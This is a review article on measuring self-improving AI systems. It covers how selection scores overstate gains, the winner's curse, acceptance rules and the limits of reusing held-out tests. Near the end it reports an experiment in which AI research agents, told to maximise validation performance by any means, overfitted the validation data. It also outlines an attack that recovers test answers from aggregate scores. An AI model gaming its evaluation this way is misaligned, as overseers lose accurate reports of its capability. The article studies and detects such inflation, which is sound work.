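# In-distribution gains and generalisation in self-improving AI systems: what evaluation on the optimised tasks can and cannot show

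## What is a self-improving AI system, and what does it mean to hold a test out?

A self-improving AI system proposes changes to itself, scores the changed version on some tasks, keeps the changes that score better, and repeats the process. Most current systems are built around a large language model. Many are agents, meaning programs in which the model works on a task over many steps, running commands, reading files and calling other software. Engineers have always improved software by trial and error, but here the AI system writes the changes and often does much of the diagnosis.

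Research on self-improving AI has grown quickly. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, found 173 preprints up to mid-October 2026 whose title or abstract used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, 153 of them from 2026. When such a system's score rises, the system may have learned something that will help it on other tasks, or it may have adapted to the particular tasks used to measure the score.

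### The loop and what it changes

In a typical round, the current version of the system attempts a set of tasks, and a marker such as a test suite or another model scores the attempts. The system looks at the failures and proposes a change. The changed version then attempts tasks, and if its score meets some rule, often just "higher than before", the change stays and the next round begins from there. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides the work into four stages: diagnose, propose, validate and deploy. It emphasises diagnosis because a single failed attempt mixes random slips with real defects, and a system that reacts to each failure separately accumulates rules against problems it never really had.

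Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write one round as

$$X_{k+1} = I_k(X_k;\, \Phi_k)$$

where $X_k$ is whatever the system changes, $\Phi_k$ is the feedback from round $k$, and $I_k$ is the mechanism that turns the old version into the new one. They call that whole mechanism the improver, scoring and selection included. Chen and colleagues use the word only for the procedure that proposes changes. Their usage is more convenient for questions of measurement, because it leaves the part that assigns the score with a name of its own.

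A self-improvement loop has to change something that later runs will use, and there are several things it could change. Self-Refine, an early method, does not do this. A model criticises and rewrites its own answer, which may improve that answer but leaves the model unchanged for the next question.

Some systems change the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) built a system called SEAL, in which the model responds to a new input by writing its own training data and sometimes settings for the training run. Finetuning on that data changes the weights, and the updated model's performance is the reward for learning to write better data. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that such a "self-edit" could in principle be any program, including one that rewrites the software around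 the model, but both projects restrict it to data and training settings.

Another method, which takes less compute, keeps the weights unchanged and edits the text that the model reads, either its prompt or a memory that it carries from task to task. ACE, one of the systems that Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested in *SelfImprove-Bench*, keeps a structured playbook of advice and revises it based on experience.

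Prompts and memory are part of a larger body of software, the *harness*, which also includes the tools and control code that turn a language model into an agent. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model edit its own harness. Their loop runs the model on a set of tasks and groups the failures by what the checker rejected and what the agent did to cause the rejection. The same model then proposes several small, distinct edits. An edit might stop the agent from repeating a command that keeps failing. Edits that pass a round of testing go into the next version of the harness.

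Finally, a loop can change the improver. In HyperAgents, which is also in *SelfImprove-Bench*, one agent edits the code of the agent that does the tasks, and the editing agent's own code can also be revised. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, is similar. The word "recursive" fits this kind of loop best, although Chen and colleagues note that permission to edit the improver does not by itself make the improver better.

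### A small example

Suppose a company has an agent that reads an employee's expense claim and calculates how much to repay under a written policy. Its instructions are a few sentences long, and it is allowed to rewrite them. The developers give it 50 old claims for which an accountant has already worked out the right amount. With the original instructions, the agent gets 30 right, or 60%. It reads the claims it got wrong, rewrites the instructions, tries all 50 again, and keeps the new instructions if it gets more claims right than before. After twenty rounds, it gets 39 right, or 78%.

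The final instructions might include a line about converting foreign currency before applying the daily limit, a line about how one hotel in Lyon prints its tax, or a line that reads "claim 17: repay 212 euros". Any of these could have corrected one wrong answer and so added the same two points. But the currency rule will help with next month's claims, the hotel rule will help occasionally, and the line about claim 17 won't help with any new claim.

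The 50 claims are the *selection set*, the tasks whose results determine which changes are kept, and 78% is the *selection score*. Other claims of the same kind, from the same company under the same policy, are *in-distribution*. Claims under a different company's policy and tasks that are not expense claims are *out-of-distribution*. A *held-out task* is one that was not used to propose, choose or tune any change.

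Held-out tasks can be in-distribution or out-of-distribution. Next month's claims are held out and in-distribution. A batch of claims from another company is out-of-distribution, but if the developers use the agent's score on it to choose which of the twenty versions to release, the batch is no longer held out.

That last point causes much confusion, because many papers use "held-out" for tasks that the improver never sees. In Self-Harness, for example, Zhang and colleagues split their tasks in two and show the improver failures from one part only. But they accept an edit only if the pass rate rises on at least one part and falls on neither, so the hidden part also helps to choose the edits. It still protects against an improver that copies down answers, but a rise on that part is weaker evidence than a rise on tasks that played no role in the selection. Chen and colleagues use a stricter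 standard, counting a task as held out only if nobody used it to select changes, checkpoints (saved versions) or hyperparameters (settings of the procedure).

A test needs a *judge* as well as tasks. The judge is whatever assigns the score, which in the example is a short script that compares the agent's figure with the accountant's. If the accountant erred in the same direction on several of the 50 claims, the loop will reward instructions that reproduce the error, and fresh claims that the same accountant has marked in the same way will appear to confirm the gain. A *held-out judge* is one that the loop cannot see, influence or optimise against, such as a second accountant who works through the held-out claims independently after the last round. The loop cannot supply this check itself because, as *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) puts it, better capability and a changed definition of success look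 like the same number from inside the loop.

### How far away to test

Held-out tasks can resemble the selection set closely or hardly at all. Xu and colleagues designed *SelfImprove-Bench* to vary this resemblance. Its tasks are mostly computer-generated games, each defined by the type of game, its difficulty and a random seed that sets the details. Changing only the seed gives a new task of the same kind, while raising the difficulty gives a harder one. The games are also grouped by the ability they mainly require (exploration, reasoning or planning), so a held-out game can require the same ability as those in the selection set or a different one. These variations form a scale of five levels, G0 to G4, which can be applied to the expense agent without much trouble.

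| Distance | For the expense agent | What a gain there would license |
|---|---|---|
| Same tasks again (G0) | The original 50 claims | The agent does better on what it practised. A list of memorised answers could do the same. |
| New tasks of the same kind (G1) | Next month's claims | The agent is better at this company's claims, as long as they stay much as they are. |
| Harder tasks (G2) | Long trips with forty receipts and three currencies | The gain survives an increase in difficulty of the sort tested. |
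| Other tasks, same ability (G3) | Checking timesheets against rules on working hours | The agent is better at applying written rules to documents, beyond expenses. |
| Tasks needing another ability (G4) | Finding a missing receipt in a mail archive | The agent has gained something general, at least across these two abilities. |

At G0, Xu and colleagues compare the agent's score on a repeated task with the score of the version from before the agent first saw that task. The agent works on other tasks before the repeat, so the repeat can show whether later changes have undone earlier ones. This makes G0 worth measuring, even though a gain there is not evidence of improvement on new tasks. At the other four levels, they run the final agent and the original one on the same target tasks.

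The boundaries between levels are not sharp, because researchers must judge whether two tasks need "the same ability", and most real tasks draw on several. Checking that a task is "new" also takes care. The generator in *SelfImprove-Bench* rejects any practice task whose description matches a test task's, but the description includes the random seed, so two tasks with different descriptions can still be the same game position. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the levels below it, and Xu and colleagues found uneven gains across levels.

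Not every system needs to pass at G4. If the company only wants its expense claims handled, a solid gain at G1 is enough, even if the system can't find lost receipts. But it is misleading to measure a gain at G0 or G1 and then describe it as if it had been shown at G3 or G4.

### Task fitting and lasting improvement

Xu and colleagues count a gain as self-improvement to the extent that it persists on instances, difficulties and tasks that the system did not encounter while it was changing. They call it *task fitting* to the extent that it is confined to the tasks used for the changes.

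The words "to the extent" matter because a single gain can be partly of each kind. Suppose the company tries both sets of instructions on 200 fresh claims. The old instructions score 60% again and the new ones score 69%. Nine of the eighteen points have carried over to new claims of the same kind. The other nine have not, though some of them may reflect luck in the original scoring rather than the agent's fitting to the original claims. The nine that carried over might disappear on timesheets. So a statement that a system has improved is incomplete without how far from the optimised tasks the gain was measured.

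A lasting improvement must persist into later sessions and help on tasks the system has not yet seen. An agent that works out the currency rule halfway through a conversation and applies it to the next ten claims meets only the second requirement if it loses the rule when the conversation ends. An agent that saves a file of 50 answers keeps them for later sessions, but they don't help it with new tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of work on robots, includes persistence in its grading of evidence, placing adaptation within a single task at the lowest level, L0, and a persistent gain in capability at L1.

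It is easy to show that a system has saved a change, but Chen and colleagues note that this does not establish that the change improves later performance. It might not, because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the model has to be able to retrieve the revised material and follow it. For example, adding a good rule to a playbook does not help an agent that ignores the rule.

The usual way to test both requirements together is to let the system learn on one set of tasks, switch off further updates, and then give it held-out tasks, as *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) describes. If updates stayed on, the system could keep learning during the test, and the result would mix that learning with the abilities it had beforehand.

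### The argument over agent benchmarks

Concern about overfitting to benchmarks predates the current wave of self-improving systems. *AI Agents That Matter*, first released by a Princeton group in July 2024, argued that benchmarks for AI agents made overfitting far too easy. These benchmarks tend to be small, typically a few hundred tasks, and a developer can write knowledge of those tasks straight into the agent's code. In principle, a lookup table could score 100% on many of these benchmarks.

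The group's example was STeP, then the top agent on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of real websites. STeP scored 35.8% using routines hand-written for specific tasks in the benchmark. For instance, it reached a user's profile on the Reddit copy by adding "/user/" and the name to the web address, which works only until the site changes its addresses. This design made sense for STeP's developers, who wanted reusable routines for tasks known in advance, but the score was misleading as a measure of how well the agent would handle the web in general. People wrote STeP's shortcuts, but a self-improvement loop can find shortcuts without anyone intending it to.

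The group's proposed remedy depends on how general the agent is meant to be. For an agent meant for one fixed kind of problem, new samples of that kind are enough. An agent meant for one task in a changing world needs samples that differ from those used in development, such as a website after a redesign. (The ladder in *SelfImprove-Bench* raises the difficulty of tasks but does not test for this sort of drift.) An agent for a whole domain, such as web browsing, needs unseen tasks, and a fully general agent needs unseen domains.

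Few benchmarks met that standard. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (May 2025 version) surveyed 33 and found a suitable held-out set in 8, counting sets that designers had only announced. These 8 included 3 of the 18 benchmarks that covered a whole domain and none of the 3 fully general ones. Seventeen of the 33 had no held-out set of any kind and no stated plan to add one.

Practice has since improved, at least in part. Several 2026 benchmarks for harness improvement, including HarnessOpt-Bench, HarnessDev and Evo-Bench, keep separate tasks for the final test. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving and found that 60% reported results on tasks that had not been used for any selection. The figure was 45% in a smaller random sample that a human coder read independently, with a third reader settling disagreements. The lower figure is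 probably more accurate, because the 60% figure relied mostly on a language model's reading of the papers, and the comparison showed that the model credited studies with held-out testing too often.

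## Why can a system's own score rise when it has not improved?

A loop that keeps whichever version scores best will appear to make progress even if none of its proposals is an improvement. Chen and colleagues analyse an extreme case in which every proposed version has exactly the same true ability as the starting version. The versions' scores still differ because each comes from a limited number of tasks, and the loop counts those differences as improvements.

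### A loop with nothing to find

Suppose a loop scores its starting version and then 99 proposals, and switches to a proposal whenever it scores higher than the current version. The current version always holds the record, so a proposal gets in only by beating every score so far. Since all the versions are equally good, each is as likely as any other to have the highest score. The first proposal has a one in two chance of beating the start, the second has a one in three chance of beating both scores before it, and the last has a chance of one in a hundred. The expected number of accepted changes is the sum of these chances:

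$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\cdots+\frac{1}{100}\approx 4.2$$

This run would log about four successive improvements, though none would make the system better. Longer runs add only a few more, and a run of 1,000 proposals would average about 6.5 in total.

The size of the false gain depends on the *standard error*, which is the typical distance between a system's score on a limited set of tasks and the accuracy it would have on an endless supply of them. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of 100 scores is on average 2.51 standard errors above the true accuracy. The starting score is on average equal to the true accuracy, so the loop will report an average gain of 2.51 standard errors.

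For a system with a true success rate of 50%, the standard error on $n$ tasks is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/n}$. With 50 tasks, the standard error is 7.1 points and the false gain is about 18 points, which would raise the score from 50% to about 68%. With 500 tasks, the standard error is 2.2 points and the false gain is about 5.6. Using ten times as many tasks reduces the false gain only to about a third, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks.

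The expense agent described earlier went from 60% to 78% on 50 claims after twenty rewrites. On the same assumptions, twenty worthless rewrites would produce a rise of about 13 points, so the 18-point rise is much weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. If the company tested the final version produced by worthless rewrites on fresh claims, with a judge whose errors were unrelated to the selection, the expected gain would be zero.

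### Shared tasks and unstable answers

These figures assume that each version's error is independent of the others'. In a real loop, all the versions usually attempt the same tasks, so their errors are related. If the 50 claims happen to be easy, every version scores too high by a similar amount, and that shared error cancels when the loop compares them. Chen and colleagues note that in the limiting case, where all the versions have identical errors, the loop accepts nothing.

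Between these extremes, if the errors of any two versions have correlation $\rho$, the expected false gain is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times its value for independent errors, but the expected number of accepted changes stays at 4.2, ignoring ties. For example, if two versions are each right half the time and disagree on a tenth of the tasks, their errors have a correlation of 0.8. That correlation reduces the expected false gain on 50 tasks from 18 points to about 8.

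The false gain can still be larger than in the independent case, because an improver that reads its failures on the selection set can write proposals that suit those particular tasks.

Apart from the choice of tasks, noise can arise because a language model can give different answers to the same question, even with settings meant to make its output repeatable. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran an untrained model on the same 200 maths problems twice. On the second pass it appeared to have learned 6 problems and lost 9, although nothing about it had changed. The main cause was batching, in which a server processes many requests together. In a separate test with 64 requests running at once, 16 of the 200 problems were marked differently between passes, compared with 4 when the requests ran one at a time. When the researchers sampled each problem 128 times and used the share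 of correct answers, only one false change remained in the original comparison.

Some published loops show the same pattern. Chen and colleagues cite Athanor, an agent system for research on model training, whose developers re-ran 23 of its best candidates. In 19 cases, the first score was higher than the average of that candidate's later scores. If the first scores had been unbiased, about half would have been higher than the later average.

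### The winner's curse

Some real proposals help and many do harm, so the best score in a round reflects both quality and luck. The resulting upward bias is called the *winner's curse*. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives the size of this bias for a loop that writes several candidates per round.

Let $K$ be the number of candidates. Each candidate has a true effect, which is its accuracy minus that of the current version over all tasks of the kind, and a measured effect on the selection set. For the candidate with the largest measured effect, the measurement is on average too high by

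$$\kappa_K\,\sigma_w\,(1-h_w^2)+\mathbb{E}[c]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many repetitions, and $\sigma_w$ is the spread (standard deviation) of the measured effects within a round. Its square, $\sigma_w^2$, equals $s^2+e_\eta^2$, where $s$ is the spread of the true effects and $e_\eta$ is the typical size of the error peculiar to each candidate. The ratio $h_w^2=s^2/\sigma_w^2$ is the share of the measured variation that is real. The factor $\kappa_K$ is the expected value of the highest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. The term $c$ is the error that all the candidates share because the loop compares them with the same current version on the same tasks. This shared error averages zero when the tasks are fresh.

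For example, suppose a round has four candidates whose true effects have a spread of 5 points, and each is measured with an error of about 7 points. Then $\sigma_w$ is 8.6 points and $h_w^2$ is 0.34. The winner will score about 8.9 points above the round's average, of which about 3 are real and 5.9 are luck. With sixteen times as many tasks, the error falls to 1.75 points and the luck to about 0.6. If the candidates do not truly differ, $h_w^2$ is zero and the winner's whole lead is luck.

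This formula covers the best-scoring candidate in every round, whether or not the loop accepts it. But only accepted candidates enter the system and its record of progress, and their scores are more biased when most proposals are harmful. A harmful proposal would be rejected if its score were accurate, so the ones that pass have unusually lucky scores.

A proposed change that lowers accuracy by 7 points can still look like an improvement if the measurement has a standard error of 7 points. The measurement error averages zero over all such proposals, but a proposal looks like an improvement only when the error in its favour exceeds 7 points, which happens about one time in six. In those cases the error averages 1.53 standard errors, or nearly 11 points, so the loop records an average gain of almost 4 points for a change that lowered accuracy by 7.

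Most proposed changes were harmful in the loops that Hu and Tang ran, in which language models rewrote their own instructions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, depending on the task, but after that only 4 to 39% of rewrites were better than the version they would replace. Correcting for acceptance made the predictions of overstatement more accurate on average. For 21 changes accepted in the first round of loops with 16 selection tasks, the uncorrected formula predicted an average overstatement of 6.0 points, the corrected formula predicted 9.0, and the observed average was 9.1. Predictions for individual models and tasks were still off by as much as 6 points.

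### What happened over whole runs

The formula describes one decision on fresh tasks, but most loops make many decisions on the same tasks. Hu and Tang tested this repeated case in a pre-registered study, writing down their design and five hypotheses before the first run. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, both small by current standards, on three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and grade-school maths (GSM8K).

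Each loop began with an instruction such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, the model received its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new instructions. The best of these replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items. The mistakes came from a separate pool, so a larger selection set gave the model no extra information. The researchers measured true accuracy on 600 held-out items and ran every condition with eight random seeds.

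| Model and task | True gain, 16 items | True gain, 256 items | Final score too high by, 16 items | Final score too high by, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance in the fourth, Banking77. On Banking77, the reported gain for loops with 16 items was 12.5 points, but their held-out accuracy fell slightly. The TREC scores were too high by similar amounts, but those loops had really improved a great deal. So a large error in the score does not mean that the whole gain is false, and nobody could have used the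 selection scores to tell the two cases apart.

The results gave less support to the other hypotheses. As predicted, a larger selection set led to larger true gains on TREC, but it made no clear difference on GSM8K. Earlier runs on Banking77 had suggested that loops with 16 items would make the system substantially worse, but this did not happen again. Four of the eight runs lost accuracy, and the average loss was well within the noise. The remaining two hypotheses, about stricter rules for accepting changes, both failed.

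Hu and Tang also found inflated gains when they repeated the loop with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, and a competent starting instruction from an earlier run. Over eight seeds with 16 selection items, the reported gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while accuracy on held-out items changed by −1.5 and 0.2 points. With 256 items, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, of which 4.6 and 2.0 were real. The researchers added four of the eight seeds after seeing the first results, so this is weaker evidence than the pre-registered study, but the overstatement was large on both tasks. A competent starting instruction leaves less real improvement to find, so luck makes up more of the reported gain.

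### Do stricter acceptance rules help?

One way to stop lucky scores from letting in bad changes is to require stronger evidence before accepting a change. Most rules for doing this compare the old and new versions task by task. A task counts as a win if only the new version solves it, and as a loss if only the old version does. A system that uses *McNemar's test* accepts the change if the wins outnumber the losses by more than coin flips would plausibly produce. Eight wins and no losses would pass at the usual 5% level, but five wins and three losses would not, even though the score went up in both cases.

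Hu and Tang tried this test and two other rules. Select-then-confirm picks the best candidate on half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half. The Bayes gate adjusts each measured gain according to how good proposals usually were in a pilot run, and accepts the candidate if the adjusted gain is still positive.

Stricter rules did better on single decisions with fresh items. With 16 items, the average keep-if-better decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, and the Bayes gate did 0.77 points better per decision, mostly by accepting far fewer changes. This advantage disappeared over whole runs. With 16 selection items, the Bayes gate finished an average of 2.1 points behind keep-if-better, and select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points behind, though neither difference was statistically significant. McNemar's test did much worse on TREC, losing 7.4 points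 with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger.

A change rarely wins on enough of sixteen items to pass McNemar's test. The loops using the test on TREC accepted only three changes in sixteen runs, and they missed the first few rewrites, which were often real improvements.

It is less clear why keep-if-better held up so well. Hu and Tang suggest a mechanism they call *lock-in*. When a version wins by luck on a reused selection set, it keeps its inflated score, which later candidates have to beat. Unless they are equally lucky on the same items, they must improve by more than the rule appears to require. The loop becomes stricter as it goes on, but it may get stuck with a version it chose partly by chance.

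A small experiment on TREC with 64 items fits this explanation. Drawing a new selection set every round removed the inherited luck, and the loops then accepted twice as many changes. The final gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 when the set stayed the same. The experiment covered only one setting with three seeds, and it did not isolate lock-in as the cause.

Others have found stricter rules more useful. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested a rule that bets half of an imaginary fund on the new version each time the old and new versions disagree on a task, and accepts the change only if the fund grows twentyfold. In runs where no substantial improvement was available, keep-if-better accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72 to 100% did not help on fresh tasks, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points. The betting rule accepted almost no changes and left accuracy about the same.

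Those 13 to 21 changes are far more than the null loop would produce. One likely reason is that the models answered with some randomness, so the current version could get a new score each time instead of keeping a lucky one that later versions had to beat. When ZayxShawn planted a real improvement for the loop to find, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained equally under both rules, and the 3-billion-parameter model's advantage under the betting rule was within the variation between seeds. The betting rule helped mainly by preventing pointless changes. Hu and Tang saw no comparable loss of accuracy in their pre-registered runs, and they tried the published betting rule only on single decisions.

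*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest results in favour of a stricter rule. Its loop edits a document of working instructions for an agent. Its rule counts wins and losses, can weigh a loss more heavily than a win, limits how many solved tasks a change may break, and applies a statistical test. The paper compares this rule with keep-if-better on five benchmarks with four models, using the same improver and budget. The stricter rule had the higher final score in all 20 combinations, by 8.73 points on average.

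Most of that advantage, 6.20 points, came from a version of the rule that compared tasks one by one but had no statistical test. The advantage was largest on benchmarks where keep-if-better had accepted edits that broke a third or more of the tasks the agent could already solve. A rule that guards against such damage helps more there than in a loop that rewrites a short instruction, which may explain part of the disagreement with Hu and Tang. The size of the advantage is uncertain because Wang and colleagues tuned their rule's settings on held-out data and report the final scores without any measure of variation between runs.

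A stricter selection rule does not make the selection score trustworthy, even if it improves the system. In the pre-registered study, final scores were still 10 to 18 points too high under select-then-confirm with 16 items, and 10 to 22 points too high under the Bayes gate. These rules change which version is kept, but the reported score still comes from the tasks used to select that version.

### The same bias in prompt optimisers

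Hu and Tang built the simple loops in that study themselves. They also tested two widely known *prompt optimisers*, programs that search for better instructions for a language model. GEPA keeps a pool of instructions, uses a model to analyse failures in small batches of training tasks, and returns the instruction that scores best on a validation set. MIPROv2 writes a fixed list of candidate instructions at the start and then searches among them. Both use a validation set as the selection set.

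With 16 validation items and a budget of 1,000 scored attempts, GEPA's reported gain on TREC was 38.8 points, but its held-out gain was 19.2. On Banking77 the reported gain was 18.8 points and the held-out gain was 1.2. On GSM8K the reported gain was 6.2 points, but the new instruction was 0.9 points worse than the original on held-out items. With 256 validation items and the same budget, the reported and held-out gains differed by at most 3 points. When the search with 16 items ran to 2,250 attempts, the overstatement on TREC grew from 19.6 to 26.5 points, as one would expect when more candidates are scored on the same few items.

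The bias is in the validation score, which is what a user of the program sees if nobody runs a separate test. It does not cast doubt on GEPA's published gains, because its developers measured accuracy on separate test sets.

A small validation set did let GEPA score about ten times as many candidates on the same budget, and the instructions it returned were about as good on held-out items as those chosen with 256 validation items. MIPROv2 did not benefit in this way, since its candidates were largely the same with either set size. On TREC, its held-out gain was 5.8 points with 16 validation items and 11.4 with 256. On Banking77 with 16 items, its reported gain was 5 points, but the instructions it returned were, on average, 1.6 points worse than the original.

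These experiments all tested instructions for short tasks with clear right answers, and the largest model had 27 billion parameters. Hu and Tang did not test agents that work over many steps or edit code. Outcomes in that kind of work tend to vary more from run to run. If this adds to the error in each candidate's score, the formula implies a larger winner's curse, other things being equal.

### Sixty-four unused items

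Scoring instructions on held-out items removes the bias from the reported gain and takes few extra evaluations. Hu and Tang set aside 64 items that the loop never used for selection, and used them to score only the starting instruction and the one in place after 19 rounds. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a loop with 16 selection items uses to score its candidates.

Across 151 runs with 16 selection items, the loops reported gains that were 10.8 points too high on average. Gains measured on the 64 unused items had no average bias, and their typical error (root mean square) was 5.7 points, compared with 15.5 for the reported gains. Discounting each winner's lead according to an estimate of $h_w^2$ requires no new items and also removed most of the average bias, but the typical error was still 10.7 points because the discount cannot correct for luck that all the candidates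 share.

An error of 5.7 points is still large compared with the average true gain in these runs, which was 6.2 points. Testing on the 64 items can show that a reported gain of 25 points is mostly luck, but it often cannot show whether a system has improved by 3 points or not at all. Doubling the number of unused items reduced the error to 4.4 points, and Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items. The items also have to remain unused, because choosing between versions by their scores on these items would bring back the winner's curse.

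## How often can a held-out test be reused?

A test set stops being held out once its scores influence later choices, even if no one sees its tasks. If the company with the expense agent locks away 100 new claims, but a developer restores an earlier version whenever the score on them falls, that score becomes biased upward like a selection score.

Enough scores can reveal a lot about a test's answers, even if each score is a single number. If each of the 100 locked claims needs only a yes or a no, someone who knows nothing about expenses can find every answer from the totals alone. She submits a random list, sees how many answers are right, and then changes them one at a time, resubmitting the list after each change. If the total goes up, the new answer is right, and if it goes down, the old one was. After 100 changes she can score 100%, but she will do no better than chance on next month's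 claims.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that gains more from the first few hundred submissions. The attacker submits lists of random answers, keeps those that score at least half, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. The lists she keeps match the true answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 questions, 400 random lists are enough for a score of about 57%. On any other questions, the vote would be right half the time. The vote's advantage over chance grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of submissions and $n$ the number of questions.

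The number of submissions matters much less if all of them exist before the first score comes back. For $k$ systems chosen in advance, every score lies within

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the system's true accuracy, with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 1,000 items and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.3 points for one system, 7.3 for a thousand and 9.4 for a million. But the formula assumes that nobody used the test items to design the systems. A self-improvement loop breaks that assumption when it writes new proposals after learning how earlier ones scored on the same items.

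### Limiting what each query reveals

Two methods from 2015 allow many queries to one test set but restrict what each query reveals. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes one of them, Thresholdout, a program that controls an analyst's access to the held-out data. The analyst can use a separate training set freely. When she proposes a model, Thresholdout compares its average scores on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold (for example, one point plus some random noise), the program returns the training score, which she already knew. If they differ by more, the model has probably overfitted the training set, and the program returns the held-out score with noise added. Each held-out score it returns uses one unit of a fixed budget, and the program shuts down when the budget runs out.

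The noise hides the contribution of any single held-out item, so the analyst's later choices cannot depend much on particular items. The technique comes from differential privacy, which protects individual records in published statistics. In theory, the number of queries that $n$ held-out items can support grows exponentially with $n$, as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than $n^2$. But the proof requires impractically large held-out sets. With the constants in the theorem, it takes about 55 million held-out items to keep 100 answers within 5 points of the truth at 95% confidence, with a budget for ten cases of overfitting.

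Dwork and colleagues also give a simpler argument, which several later methods use. If everything the analyst has learned from the test set fits into $b$ bits, those bits can take at most $2^b$ values, so there are at most $2^b$ models she could propose next. Anyone who knew her method could list those models without looking at the test set, so the formula for systems chosen in advance applies, with $2^b$ in place of $k$. Ten bits of feedback therefore reduce the accuracy of the test's estimates about as much as testing a thousand systems chosen beforehand.

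The Ladder applies this idea to the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. It reports a participant's new score only if it beats her previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. If the margin is one point, her score can improve at most about a hundred times, however often she submits, so everything she learns from the leaderboard can be written as a short list of improvements. With $k$ submissions and $n$ test examples, the worst-case error grows with the cube root of $\log(kn)/n$, while on an ordinary leaderboard it can grow with $\sqrt{k/n}$. Blum and Hardt simulated their attack on 4,000 labels and found that the ordinary leaderboard became strongly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from random submissions.

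A participant with several accounts can get around the restriction. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) derives a bound in which the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A laboratory that runs twenty copies of a loop against one test set and pools the results is in a similar position.

### Why has overfitting been so mild?

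Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 real submissions to a contest on the competition website Kaggle. The rankings hardly changed, because there had been little overfitting to correct.

Larger checks also found less overfitting than the worst case allows. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reviews two, both from 2019. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections on which researchers had compared models for years. Models were less accurate on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets largely carried over, which suggests that overfitting from reuse was not the main reason for the drop. Roelofs and colleagues compared the public and final rankings of over a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

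There are several possible explanations. Competing models tend to make the same mistakes, so there are fewer chances for one to score higher by luck, and questions with many possible answers are harder to overfit than yes-or-no questions. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who look only for clear improvements on their previous best are in effect already using the Ladder. The lock-in that Hu and Tang suggest for keep-if-better loops would work similarly.

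Bertran and colleagues tested a different explanation, that successful strategies in machine learning have short descriptions. A researcher may see thousands of scores but often ends up with a short list of familiar choices about the type of model and how to train it, which can capture little of a test set's quirks. Researchers can test this explanation with AI research agents because a fresh agent has no information about an earlier run except what is in its prompt.

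In the first experiment, an agent called the explorer developed models for eight tasks, including image classification, language modelling and prediction from census data. It saw a validation score after each attempt. A second agent summarised the explorer's strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third agent, the reproducer, received only this summary, the training data and some starter code. The reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's result, or beat it, for 38 of the explorers' 41 new records. With an empty summary, it matched only the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries carried the strategy. In a separate test on a language model with about 30 non-default settings, the reproducer needed a summary of more than 8 tokens, and 16 were enough.

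The second experiment restricted the explorer's feedback. After each attempt it learned only whether the new model had beaten the best so far. On all eight tasks it did as well as with full scores, or slightly better. Since this feedback is so limited, the counting argument gives a margin of error for the explorer's own models. In a run of at most $T$ attempts, the first $j$ improvements can occur at $\binom{T-1}{j-1}$ different sets of positions, because the first attempt always counts as an improvement. The margin for the $j$-th improvement is therefore

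$$\varepsilon_j=\sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\left(2\binom{T-1}{j-1}/\delta_j\right)}{2n}}$$

where $\delta_j$ is the share of the total error probability assigned to that improvement. With 50 attempts, up to seven improvements and 5,000 validation items, there are about 14 million possible histories by the seventh improvement, but the margin has grown only from 2.4 to 4.7 points. A sharper version of the bound gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points on the five classification tasks. The actual differences between validation and held-out accuracy were between 0.0 and 1.9 points.

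The same agents overfitted badly when encouraged to. In a third experiment, the researchers gave the explorers direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise validation performance by any means. For several tasks, the researchers also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 records, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. Reproducers working from 128-token summaries fell short at all 38 of these, and at only 6 of the other 64. Failure to reproduce a result from a short description can therefore reveal overfitting, at least when it is this blatant.

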